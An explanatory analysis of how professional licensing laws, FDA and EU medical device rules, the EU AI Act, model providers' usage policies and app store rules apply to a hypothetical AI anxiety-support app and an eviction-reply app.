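The best-known recent cases, against DoNotPay and Character Technologies, concern well-funded, well-publicised companies, but the laws also apply to individuals. Pennsylvania's covers "any person", Illinois's names individuals, and the *Reynoso* ruling applied to the owner of the bankruptcy website as well as his business. He had used software to do a lawyer's work for strangers, and it made no difference to the court that the software had filled in the forms.

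In practice, obscurity protects small developers. Pennsylvania's investigator found Emilie by typing one word into a search box on a site with 20 million monthly users. The anxiety app is far smaller and has no public record of its conversations, so a regulator would probably first hear of it through a complaint, which a subscriber who believes the app is helping has no reason to make.

### Britain protects the title

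Britain relies much more on protected titles. Under the Medical Act 1983, falsely claiming to be a registered doctor is a crime, but no general rule stops an unregistered person from offering to treat illness. The law protects the title "clinical psychologist" but lets anyone use "psychologist", "counsellor" or "psychotherapist". The anxiety app's maker could therefore market it in London as an AI psychotherapist without breaking a licensing rule, although advertising and medical device law would still apply.

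In England and Wales, too, anyone may give legal advice. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain tasks, including conducting litigation and preparing some court documents for payment. A tenant's formal reply in an eviction case may well be such a document, so the eviction app would be the programmer's bigger licensing problem there.

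## When is a tool a medical device?

Unlike licensing boards, medical device regulators judge products rather than people, and their rules apply equally to a programmer and a professor of psychiatry. They don't regulate the eviction app, and neither the United States nor the EU has a regulator that approves legal software before sale. Whether the anxiety app is a medical device depends largely on how its maker describes it.

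### Intended use

In American law a medical device is a product intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the body's structure or functions. Software can meet that definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers the maker's intention from sources such as labels, advertisements, the app store page and the company's public statements. If an anxiety app's store page promises treatment, the programmer's private view that the app is a toy does not exempt it.

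Makers of all but the simplest devices need the FDA's permission to sell them. In the most common route, the 510(k), the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through a De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires large clinical trials.

Most mental health apps are sold as consumer wellness products that the FDA has not reviewed, according to the agency's 2025 briefing for its advisers.

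### The wellness exit

In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a device to exclude software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under its current guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), FDA also does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to determine whether they are devices.

A product falls into the FDA's general wellness category if its maker intends it only for general wellness and it poses a low risk. The maker can make claims about relaxation, stress, sleep, self-esteem or mental sharpness as long as they don't mention a disease. A maker may mention a chronic condition if experts accept that healthy habits help with it, but can say only that the product may reduce the risk of the condition or help people live well with it. One of the FDA's examples is software that records sleep, work and exercise and "may help living well with anxiety".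 A claim that a product "helps treat an anxiety disorder" takes it out of the wellness category.

Suppose the programmer drafts two store pages for the same anxiety app.

| Store page | Status in the United States | Needed from the FDA before launch |
|---|---|---|
| "Relax, handle everyday stress and sleep better" | Wellness product, if a chatbot counts as low risk | Nothing |
| "Chat-based therapy that treats panic attacks and anxiety disorders" | Medical device | Authorisation, probably after a clinical trial |

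The model, the system prompt and the subscribers could be identical in both cases. The second page might even be more accurate, since people who have panic attacks are likely to be among the app's most enthusiastic users.

The condition about risk is harder to apply. A product fails it if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that may be unsafe without specific regulatory controls. The FDA evidently had physical products in mind. A chatbot could arguably fail on the last point, given how Wysa responded to signs of bulimia, but the agency hasn't ruled on that. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA's commissioner presented the revised guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text never mentions AI. The FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment.

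Under another passage, a product loses its wellness status if it gives treatment guidance or prompts the user to take a specific clinical action. The passage appears in a discussion of wearable sensors, so the FDA may not have meant it for chatbots. Taken literally, though, it would give the developer a reason not to let the anxiety app tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance.

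### Software that advises clinicians

The same 2016 law exempts some software that supports professionals, provided it meets four conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes how the FDA now interprets them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and its recommendations must go to a health professional. That professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation (quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026) instead of relying mainly on the software.

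The programmer could turn the anxiety app into a tool like this. It would read a psychologist's notes, suggest that a client's worries look more like obsessive-compulsive disorder, and list the remarks that support that suggestion. The app can't use this exemption in its present form because it advises patients directly, and such software is generally a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The exemption requires the user, not the maker, to hold a credential.

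The exemption works only if the professional actually checks the tool's suggestions. People tend to accept a computer's suggestions, especially late in a long day, and the reasons a language model gives for an answer are not always what produced it.

### What the FDA's advisers said

On November 6, 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI devices for mental health. By then it had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

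FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a discussion that began with a hypothetical patient. A doctor has diagnosed depression, the patient refuses therapy but is willing to try software, and the doctor prescribes a chatbot for use at home. The committee thought that such a device could bring help sooner, especially in rural areas. It wanted a doctor to look for physical causes first and to agree on a plan with the patient in case things got worse. Members wanted trials with a stronger comparison than a waiting list, which the Therabot trial used. They also wanted makers to exclude as few patients as possible and to report how often the device missed a danger.

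The FDA next asked about selling the chatbot without a prescription to people who already had a diagnosis, then about letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and finally about letting it do so for several conditions related to sadness. The committee judged all three significantly riskier than the prescription version, and the last the riskiest. It would consider even the first only for mild depression.

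The anxiety app is closest to that last version, because it covers both anxiety and low mood without a clinician or a diagnosis. If the programmer sells it as a treatment, it is the kind of product that worried the FDA's advisers most, but the FDA doesn't intend to examine it if it is sold as stress relief.

The committee only advises, and its members did not vote on a rule. One speaker, the clinical researcher Patricia Arean, suggested treating chatbots more like clinicians, with standards for the development team, reviews of transcripts and continuing supervision.

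### What the FDA has done since

The FDA still doesn't seem to have authorised a generative AI device for mental health. Moen (2026) counted 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI devices in September and found no such device among them. Moen's tracker, *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, is published by an app maker.

The FDA has, however, let one such device into use without authorisation. In a pilot programme called TEMPO, selected makers can supply devices to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, while they collect data on the results. One maker, Limbic, supplies Unpacked, which delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone in an AI voice. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that clinicians review each patient's sessions, receive safety alerts and can take over. Limbic submitted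 more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, and set up its own medical group. According to the FDA's *TEMPO Pilot Participants*, the agency has not yet evaluated how well the pilot devices work.

In August 2026 the agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices of every kind. The paper proposes grading risk by how much the software does on its own and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the proposed review as modelled on how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge, supervised practice and regular re-examination. The company that makes the finished device would have to evaluate it, so the anxiety app's programmer could not rely only on a model provider's test results.

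The paper does not settle which functions count as devices in the first place, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and that is what the programmer most needs to know. Nor does it change any policy. The FDA stopped taking comments on October 19 after receiving hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

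### UpDoc

The FDA has cleared at least one product in which patients talk to a language model. It cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026.

A doctor chooses the patient's insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. A fixed algorithm uses the doctor's rule to calculate the next dose, and the language model handles the conversation. The law firm Steptoe describes this as keeping the AI "on a short leash".

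FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model. It compares the app with an older insulin-dosing system, d-Nav, and lists usability tests and software checks but no clinical studies. The company has advance permission to make certain updates, provided the dosing logic stays deterministic, meaning the same readings always produce the same dose. The conversation still carries some risk, because a model that mistakes "one fifteen" for "one fifty" would give the algorithm a wrong number.

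UpDoc's design is sensible, but the anxiety app can't copy most of it. Insulin dosing can be separated into conversation and arithmetic, whereas in therapy the conversation is the treatment. The programmer could write the crisis messages in advance and have ordinary code send them, but the model would still write everything else.

### Woebot, and the case against these rules

Woebot's makers sought FDA approval for it. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched it in 2017 as a scripted chatbot, and about 1.5 million people eventually used it. In 2021 the FDA gave Breakthrough Device status to a version for postpartum depression. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. By then language models had overtaken scripted chatbots, and Darcy said the agency had not worked out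 how to regulate the models.

That is a founder's account of a failed business, and the failure probably had other causes. ChatGPT was free, and insurers were reluctant to pay for therapy software even when the FDA had authorised it. Pear Therapeutics, which sold FDA-authorised apps for addiction and insomnia, went bankrupt in 2023.

Still, Woebot's shutdown supports a serious objection to the rules, which is that they reward companies for claiming less, whether or not their products are any safer. A company that says its chatbot treats depression has to pay for trials and wait for a decision. A competitor that promises "emotional support" can launch next week with no evidence, and may reach the same depressed people. At the committee's hearing, Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association described a grey area of products that companies market as one thing and people use as another.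 Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the FDA's distinction flawed because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Joe Braidwood gave much the same reason for closing Yara.

The makers of wellness apps disagree. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, told the committee that a well-designed wellness chatbot carries little risk and that existing guidance is enough. Slingshot AI's slides show a user who has lost a job and a partner and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. An ordinary chatbot names the Willis Tower and gives its height, while Ash checks whether the user is safe. The company chose this example, and it weakens its case that existing guidance is enough, because Ash is low risk only thanks to safeguards that the wellness policy doesn't require of its competitors.

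The FDA says scrutiny should be in proportion to risk. Gioia Guerrieri of the FDA told the committee that the agency separates software that is not a device, low-risk software that it chooses to leave alone, and devices that it reviews. Congress has excluded some wellness software from the FDA's authority. The agency's guidance warns that wellness status doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

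The agency can also act when it considers a wellness product a medical device. In July 2025 it warned Whoop, which sells a fitness wristband, that a feature estimating blood pressure made the product a device. But six months later, the revised guidance accepted such estimates for wellness purposes if the maker had validated them.

The FDA is considering a lighter first review for makers who seek authorisation, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. The change might have helped Woebot, but it would not affect apps whose makers never apply.

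### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar test, called "intended purpose". Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, predicting, treating or alleviating disease in individual people. Regulators judge the maker's intent from the label, the instructions and the sales material. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a device, so the anxiety app would again be a device under one of its store pages but not the other.

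The EU is stricter once software counts as a device. Its classes run from I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa and moves up if a mistake could cause serious harm or death. For example, EU guidance places a cognitive therapy program that diagnoses its user and adapts the treatment of depression in class III, the same class as pacemakers. An anxiety app sold as a treatment could easily be put in class III too.

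Its maker would need a quality management system, a record of identified risks and what it has done about them, technical documentation, and clinical evidence that the product works. The maker must also name a person responsible for compliance, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national government, must inspect all this before the product can carry the CE mark and go on sale. The programmer would not have to be a psychologist, though it would be hard to produce the clinical evidence without one. The rules also need to be enforced, since the AI Doctor app became popular in the EU without any such approval.

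### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. This definition covers the anxiety app's programmer as well as OpenAI or Anthropic. The heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems. These include AI medical devices that need a notified body's inspection, so the treatment version of the anxiety app would be high-risk. For the stress-relief version, the programmer mainly has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Legal tools are high-risk when courts use them to research or apply the law, which doesn't cover the eviction app because it works for tenants.

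Article 25 covers people who change what somebody else's system is for. If a customer relabels a firm's general office chatbot as a treatment for depression, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the full duties, including risk management, documentation, logging, human oversight and a conformity assessment. Breaching these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two.

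The original firm stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the new provider can reasonably expect. It can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. So one sentence in the terms of sale could leave the customer with all the duties and much less help in meeting them.

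The anxiety app's programmer is probably a provider even without Article 25, because the app is a new system built on a bought model. The Act separately requires companies that sell general-purpose models to give developers documentation about what the models can and cannot do.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, which have not started yet. For uses on the Act's own list, such as the courts' research tools, the start date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. But the device rules are already in force, so the programmer would need a notified body's certificate to sell the treatment version in Berlin today.

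## What do model providers require of developers?

The stress-relief version of the anxiety app needs no permission from regulators in Washington or Berlin, but its programmer, like anyone who opens an account with a model provider, had to accept the company's usage policy. The policy is part of a private contract, so the provider can't fine a developer or take away a licence. But it can switch off the API key, and the app would stop answering its 5,000 subscribers that same minute, faster than any licensing board could act.

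### OpenAI's "appropriate involvement"

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, 2026, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Developers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials, as the character Emilie did in Pennsylvania. A separate rule requires human review before anyone automates high-stakes actions in areas such as law, housing and medicine.

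OpenAI does not list which advice requires a licence, so the requirement depends on where the user lives. Illinois reserves therapy for licensed professionals, Colorado does not restrict self-care tools, and in Britain anyone may work as a counsellor. The anxiety app could therefore give two subscribers the same advice and break OpenAI's rule with only one of them.

The company doesn't define "appropriate involvement" either. It might mean that a psychologist reads every reply before the subscriber does, or that one approved the system prompt once and hasn't looked at it since. A developer who wants to keep compliance costs down will prefer the second reading, which the text doesn't rule out.

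The eviction app is a clearer case, because writing a court reply for a particular tenant is legal work in many American states and no lawyer is involved. The app probably doesn't break OpenAI's separate rule on high-stakes actions, because the tenant reads the draft and files it personally. That rule requires only human review, and the reviewer doesn't need to know any law. The app would break it if the programmer added a button that sent the reply straight to the court.

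### Anthropic's qualified person

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (version of November 12, 2026) is much more specific. It lists eleven areas in which a recommendation to or about an individual counts as high-risk. The medical area covers diagnosing someone, interpreting their symptoms, and recommending or changing a treatment, and it expressly includes mental health conditions. The legal area covers telling a person what to do in a specific matter and preparing documents for them to sign or file, which is all the eviction app does.

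A qualified person must review each of these recommendations before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and remains responsible for its accuracy. Anthropic defines a qualified person as someone with the "training or experience to evaluate the output in that field", who also holds a licence if the law requires one for the activity. A psychologist who qualified abroad, for example, may have the necessary knowledge but not be allowed to do the work in Illinois.

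The developer must also tell people that AI produced the advice. Any public chatbot must disclose that it isn't human, at least at the start of each session or somewhere in the interface.

Reviewing replies before delivery is expensive. The anxiety app sends a million replies a month. If a psychologist spent only 15 seconds on each, that would take about 4,200 hours a month, or 26 full-time people. If software could pick out the one reply in twenty that assesses or treats somebody, reviewing those 50,000 replies would take about 210 hours. But panic attacks happen at night, and keeping one reviewer on duty at all hours takes about 730 hours a month. At an assumed $50 an hour, that costs $36,500, which is more than the $35,500 the app has left each month after the stores' commission and the bill for Claude Sonnet.

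The eviction app has an easier timetable but a worse price. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each draft adds $50 to a document that costs the programmer 5.5 cents.

Such review is possible when somebody pays for it, as with the coaches on the school app Sonar. Koko's helpers were ordinary users and would not have met Anthropic's definition.

### General information and wellness

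Anthropic exempts work that is related to high-risk advice but is not itself such advice. General information is exempt as long as the app doesn't apply it to the individual's circumstances, so an app may explain what an eviction law provides or how a treatment works. Wellness content, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition or exercise, is exempt too. An app may also help people understand a diagnosis or advice that a qualified person has already given them.

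The anxiety app gives general information when it replies, "Panic attacks usually peak within about ten minutes." The reply "What you describe sounds like a panic attack, so your heart is probably fine" interprets one person's symptoms, and Anthropic requires a qualified person to see it first. A chatbot could send only the first kind of reply, but subscribers describe their own symptoms and pay for answers about them, so a model that kept to general facts would feel evasive.

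The FDA's test depends mainly on what the maker claims, while Anthropic's depends on the model's responses to users. Calling the app a stress-relief companion would therefore change its status with the FDA but not with Anthropic, if subscribers still got opinions on their symptoms. Anthropic's test is better because it is based on what could hurt someone, but it's much harder for outsiders to apply, since hardly anyone can read the conversations, while store pages are public.

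Taken literally, Anthropic's rule is as awkward in emergencies as the FDA's passage on clinical actions, because Anthropic counts interpreting someone's symptoms for triage as high-risk advice. Developers can avoid this problem because Anthropic exempts fixed rules that the model carries out without judging the individual, such as showing the same emergency message to everyone who mentions chest pain.

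That exemption might also cover the eviction app if the programmer rebuilt it around the lawyer-approved templates that North Carolina's rule requires. A model that only copied in names, dates and amounts would arguably exercise no judgement about the tenant, but choosing the template for the tenant's case would probably still count as judgement.

Internal drafting is exempt as well. A legal aid office could have Claude draft eviction replies, provided that its own lawyers decided what went to the tenant. An app that drafts these replies for tenants would therefore comply with almost no changes if it were sold to lawyers instead.

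### Google bans the medical advice

Google's rule for developers is the bluntest. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the models in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or in any way that a medical device regulator oversees or must approve. The terms make no exception for professionals, so a psychiatrist who checked every reply would still breach them. A March 2024 version of the terms already had the same prohibition, word for word.

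The clause about regulators works against careful developers. A programmer who asks the FDA to authorise the anxiety app breaks Google's terms, while one who sells it as stress relief may not. Serious companies can avoid the restriction by using Google Cloud, Google's service for businesses, directly, because these terms don't cover it. In Europe, the clause may also spare Google the duty to help such customers under Article 25 of the AI Act.

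Google also bars developers from using the API in any product directed at people under 18 or likely to attract them. This could rule out the anxiety app even if it never gave medical advice, because many anxious teenagers could download it. Anthropic allows products for minors, with extra safeguards.

Google's rules on law are much looser. Its API terms warn people not to rely on the models for legal or mental health advice, but this disclaimer doesn't prohibit anything. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars automated decisions made without human supervision that harm someone's rights in areas such as law and housing. The eviction app drafts a document and leaves the decisions to the tenant, so it seems to comply. The policy also bars misleading claims of expertise made "in order to deceive", which the programmer can avoid by not calling the app a lawyer.

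Google may use anything sent through its free tier to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. The terms tell developers not to send anything sensitive there. The programmer can test the anxiety app on the free tier with invented conversations, but should not send a real subscriber's account of their panic attacks through it.

### Meta's rule travels with a download

Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so developers can run the models on their own or rented computers. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including law, medicine and health, and Meta attached the same clause to Llama 3. In effect, the clause repeats the licensing laws, which leave unclear whether a chatbot is practicing a profession, and adds no requirement of its own.

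Meta doesn't see the messages, has no access key to disable, and would have to hear about a breach from someone else. It did try to build some of the caution into the model. Stanford CRFM's comparison *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid "unqualified advice", including medical and legal advice. The training used people's ratings of the model's answers. But anyone with the weights can train the model further, so a developer who finds it too cautious about depression can make it less cautious.

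### Both apps under all four sets of rules

The table assumes the apps as the programmer built them, with no psychologist and no lawyer.

| Rules | Anxiety app | Eviction app |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Breach wherever the law reserves such advice for licence holders | Probably a breach in many American states |
| Anthropic | Breach whenever it assesses or treats a subscriber without review | Breach with every document |
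| Google's Gemini API | Breach if it gives medical advice, or if teenagers are likely to use it | Probably allowed |
| Meta's Llama | Breach only if the law treats it as unlicensed practice | The same |

If the programmer now hired a psychologist for one day a month to read 1% of the conversations, that might satisfy OpenAI's requirements. It wouldn't satisfy Anthropic's, because the psychologist would read the advice after the subscriber had. Google's ban would apply regardless of the review, and for Llama the answer would depend on the state.

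Google's terms are the most favorable to the eviction app, even though people use it once, under a deadline, with their home at stake. Google probably wrote its ban with hospitals and medical regulators in mind, and legal software has no equivalent regulator.

A developer who finds one company's policy too strict, or who loses an account, can switch to another company. Connecting the anxiety app to a different model might take an afternoon. Yara ran on models from three of these four companies at once.

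### How OpenAI stopped approving apps

OpenAI used to act much like a regulator. In its early years of selling models, it required developers to submit their applications and wait for approval, and its guidelines listed uses it would almost always approve and uses it would not. By March 2022 it called this process App Review.

OpenAI made the change in two steps, according to its changelog. On October 25, 2022, it let developers launch an app without waiting once they had submitted it, as long as they followed the policies. On November 9, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps and said it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

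Approving every app would soon have become impractical anyway. By January 2024 users had made more than 3 million custom GPTs, and reviewing each for one minute would have taken one person about 25 working years. But spending an hour on each of the 6,233 medical GPTs that Ogundoyin and colleagues found in the store would have taken one person about three years, which a company of OpenAI's size could have managed. So the scale of the market explains why OpenAI gave up reviewing everything, but not why it reviewed none of the medical chatbots in this way.

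In February 2023 OpenAI gave more specific guidance on what it disallowed in industries it considered high-risk. An October 2025 copy of its *Usage policies* contains the direct predecessor of today's rule. That earlier rule barred customers from providing "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved, with law and medicine as examples.

In response to that wording, the betting platform Kalshi announced on social media that ChatGPT would no longer give health or legal advice, and later deleted the post. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air* reports that Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI team, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The article describes the rule as a restatement of existing limits.

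A year later, OpenAI moved from banning the advice to banning the tools. It published the new text on October 21, 2026, and the text took effect on November 20. The changelog lists only clearer requirements for high-stakes uses, but the new wording also changes who is covered. Under the old rule, someone who used ChatGPT to help a neighbour answer an eviction notice was arguably providing tailored legal advice. The new rule covers developers, meaning people who build or offer tools. OpenAI also dropped the words "such as legal or medical advice", so developers now have to work out from the licensing laws alone which advice the rule means.

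### Anthropic's high-risk rules since 2024

Anthropic started later and has added detail with each version. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) announced its first high-risk requirements in May 2024, and they took effect on June 6. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) required "a qualified professional in that field" to review advice before the public received it, but did not explain who qualified. The policy listed broad kinds of product, including anything that affected healthcare decisions or gave legal guidance, and software that published journalism automatically.

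In September 2025 Anthropic limited the requirements to output that reaches consumers. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) describes this as a clarification and explains that more businesses were using Claude internally. The requirements no longer applied to a tool that a hospital buys for its own doctors, but they still applied to an anxiety app for consumers.

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's usage policy replaced the broad product categories with lists of particular recommendations. It also replaced "qualified professional" with "qualified person", a term Anthropic now defines. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) notes that journalism is no longer on the high-risk list.

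Anthropic's change to its wellness exemption may affect the anxiety app. In 2024 the policy exempted wellness "advice" on topics such as sleep and stress. It now exempts wellness "content", and gives education as an example. A chatbot that suggests a bedtime to a particular insomniac gives advice, so it might have been safer under the old wording. Still, the current policy applies only to replies that assess or treat a condition, so a suggested bedtime probably needs no reviewer unless the insomnia is the condition being assessed or treated.

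Both companies have become more specific about how developers must act. Only OpenAI ever checked developers' conduct before launch, and it stopped doing so just before the market grew.

### Does anyone check?

All three companies that run their models on their own computers monitor how customers use them. Anthropic can warn customers or slow, limit, suspend or close their accounts. OpenAI can withdraw access, and customers can appeal. According to the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human review, notifies offenders, and may impose restrictions after repeated breaches. Those restrictions can extend to the whole Google account.

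Google does suspend people, sometimes more harshly than it later thinks wise. In late November 2026 a developer lost an entire Google account in a dispute over Antigravity, the company's coding tool, which drew the attention of Elon Musk and other prominent figures. Sharma (2026) reports in *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy* that Google then changed Antigravity's terms so that users who break them lose access only to the coding tool. The dispute did not involve health or law, but it shows that losing an account is a real risk.

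Google may not be monitoring for medical advice. The examples on its help page include fraud, privacy violations and attempts to get round the safety filters, but not unqualified advice. Under the API terms, Google logs paying customers' messages for a limited time, and its only stated purposes are to detect breaches of the Prohibited Use Policy and to make legal disclosures. The ban on medical advice is in the API terms rather than that policy, so on a literal reading Google doesn't keep the logs to enforce it.

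Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports how often people broke its election rules. In a sample of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.002% included requests that broke the rules, which would be about five conversations. So Anthropic can measure how often people break a particular rule, at least on its consumer app. The figure doesn't help with therapy apps, where the breach is the lack of a psychologist and every message may look kind and reasonable.

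A rule about human review is difficult to enforce mainly because the provider cannot see whether the review happens. The provider receives a request and returns a reply, and any review takes place afterwards on the developer's server. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires a developer to name the reviewer, submit a licence number or keep a record of what the reviewer changed. A developer could claim that a psychologist reviews the replies when none does, and the false claim would go unnoticed unless someone asked.

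The provider could find out whether a psychologist reviews the anxiety app's replies before users see them. The app resends the recent conversation with every request, so the provider can see how quickly each exchange follows the last. If a subscriber answers a reply about her symptoms ten seconds after the model wrote it, and this goes on for half an hour, no psychologist is reading the replies first. The provider also receives the system prompt, which describes the product in plain English. An automated search for prompts that set up a counsellor, combined with the timing, would probably find most apps like this one. It would not work for the eviction app, because a tenant who gets one document and leaves produces no series of exchanges to time.

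The audit of medical GPTs used only public information and judged that half of those it tested broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI had the same information and much more, so if the audit was even roughly right, the company left many GPTs that broke its policy in the store.

### Providers can vet customers when they want to

Anthropic blocks some requests about cybersecurity and biology as they arrive, because knowledge that protects a network can also be used to attack one. Customers with a good reason can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic adjusts the safeguards for those who meet the criteria.

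OpenAI also vets some customers. Agencies need its approval to use its models for national security or law enforcement, and companies need approval to resell direct access to the models. OpenAI says that building an app on a model doesn't by itself make someone a reseller. Customers must also apply to use the legal version of its top model.

So the programmer would need approval to resell bare access to GPT-6.2, but needs none to sell the same model as a counsellor for anxious people. The rules differ because a hacker or a weapons maker can harm thousands of strangers, and a reseller can hide who the real customers are. A bad therapy app harms its own subscribers, usually one at a time and out of sight. But providers already check some customers, and checking whether a developer employs a licensed psychologist should be easier than judging whether a biologist means well, because state boards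 publish the names of licence holders.

### Do the rules mainly shift the blame?

The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask the models for legal and medical advice after the October 2025 change, and concluded that the revisions "essentially attempt to limit liability". In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, a commentator named Leong saw an intention to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible.

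The best evidence for this is that OpenAI changed the rule but not the model. If the company had thought tailored advice too dangerous without a professional, it could have trained the model to withhold it. Revenue is further evidence, since the provider earns about $7,000 a month from the anxiety app on a mid-priced model whether or not a psychologist reads any of the replies.

However, a model that refused health questions would fail people who only want to know what a test result means, and most of them have no psychologist or lawyer to ask. It is reasonable to let the model answer and put conditions on developers who build a business on its answers. Holding the developer responsible also makes sense, since only the developer sees the whole product and decides what to promise. The charge fits Anthropic less well than OpenAI. Anthropic defines a qualified person and lists the exceptions,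 which a company that only wanted someone else to blame would not need to do, and a vague rule would scare off fewer customers.

Baker Donelson and Leong wrote about the 2025 text, which could be read as a warning to ordinary users. The 2026 text shifts the responsibility to developers, who are better able to meet it. But if nobody verifies that they do, the requirement still serves mostly to assign blame afterwards. Conscientious developers will read Anthropic's policy and hire a reviewer or drop the idea, but careless ones will accept it without complying, and subscribers will see the same disclaimer whether or not there was a reviewer.

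The providers make no matching promise to the developer. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) do promise to cover API customers against some claims over the model's output, but only those about other people's intellectual property.

### What the providers offer themselves

The rules are harder to defend because model providers also sell to hospitals and law firms, and their own chatbots compete with apps like these for users.

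On November 10, 2026, eight months after it last updated the API terms that ban clinical use, Google announced its own medical product. *Introducing Gemini for healthcare* (Kurian, 2026) describes it as a version of Google's general AI agent built for the industry. The product is in preview, and *Google turns Gemini towards medical paperwork* (Tate, 2026) reports that it is aimed at medical paperwork. Google's case is not as bad as it looks, because handling a hospital's paperwork is very different from counselling its patients, and the hospital's own staff stand between the software and the patients.

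Google also publishes a set of models for building health software, with separate rules. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars misleading claims of expertise, as its general policy does. Google seems to steer health work away from its ordinary API and towards products and contracts designed for it, which is defensible. A lone programmer can take either route, but will find it hard to qualify for anything open only to hospitals.

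The main difficulty is general chatbots. Someone who describes a racing heart to ChatGPT or Claude gets an answer about their own symptoms, and a tenant who pastes in an eviction notice may get a full draft reply. No professional reviews either answer. This doesn't break the policies, because the providers wrote them for customers who give advice to other people, not for themselves. If the anxiety app passed on the same words from the same model, Anthropic would require a qualified person to read them first.

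A specialised app invites more trust than a general chatbot. People who subscribe to something sold for anxiety expect it to know about anxiety, and its programmer has written instructions that may make the model worse, for example by telling it to be reassuring. The provider has also tested its own chatbot on far more people than the programmer ever will. These are good reasons for asking more of the app, but weaker reasons for requiring a psychologist for the app and nothing of the chatbot, which hears from far more suicidal people in a week than the app ever will.

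## What do app stores require of developers?

A model provider never sees the finished anxiety app, but Apple and Google can open it before any subscriber does. Both companies require developers to provide a working log-in so that reviewers can try the whole product. Apple promises in its *App Review Guidelines*, the rulebook for its App Store, that experts review every app, and it rejects many. *Apple's rule 2.3.14 bans discount prices in App Store creative assets* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Apple's figure of more than 150,000 apps with safety problems stopped last year. That figure covers all apps, not only health apps.

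### A company instead of a person

Under Apple's rule 5.1.1(ix), an app that serves a highly regulated field or needs sensitive information from its users "should be submitted by a legal entity that provides the services", not by an individual developer. Apple added the rule in March 2020, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines on Spam, Push Notifications* (2020). Its examples of regulated fields are financial services, healthcare, gambling, legal cannabis, air travel and crypto exchanges. Apple added crypto exchanges in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). Legal services are not among the examples, but a reviewer could still object to an iPhone version of the eviction app, since the list is open-ended and a tenant's rent arrears are sensitive information.

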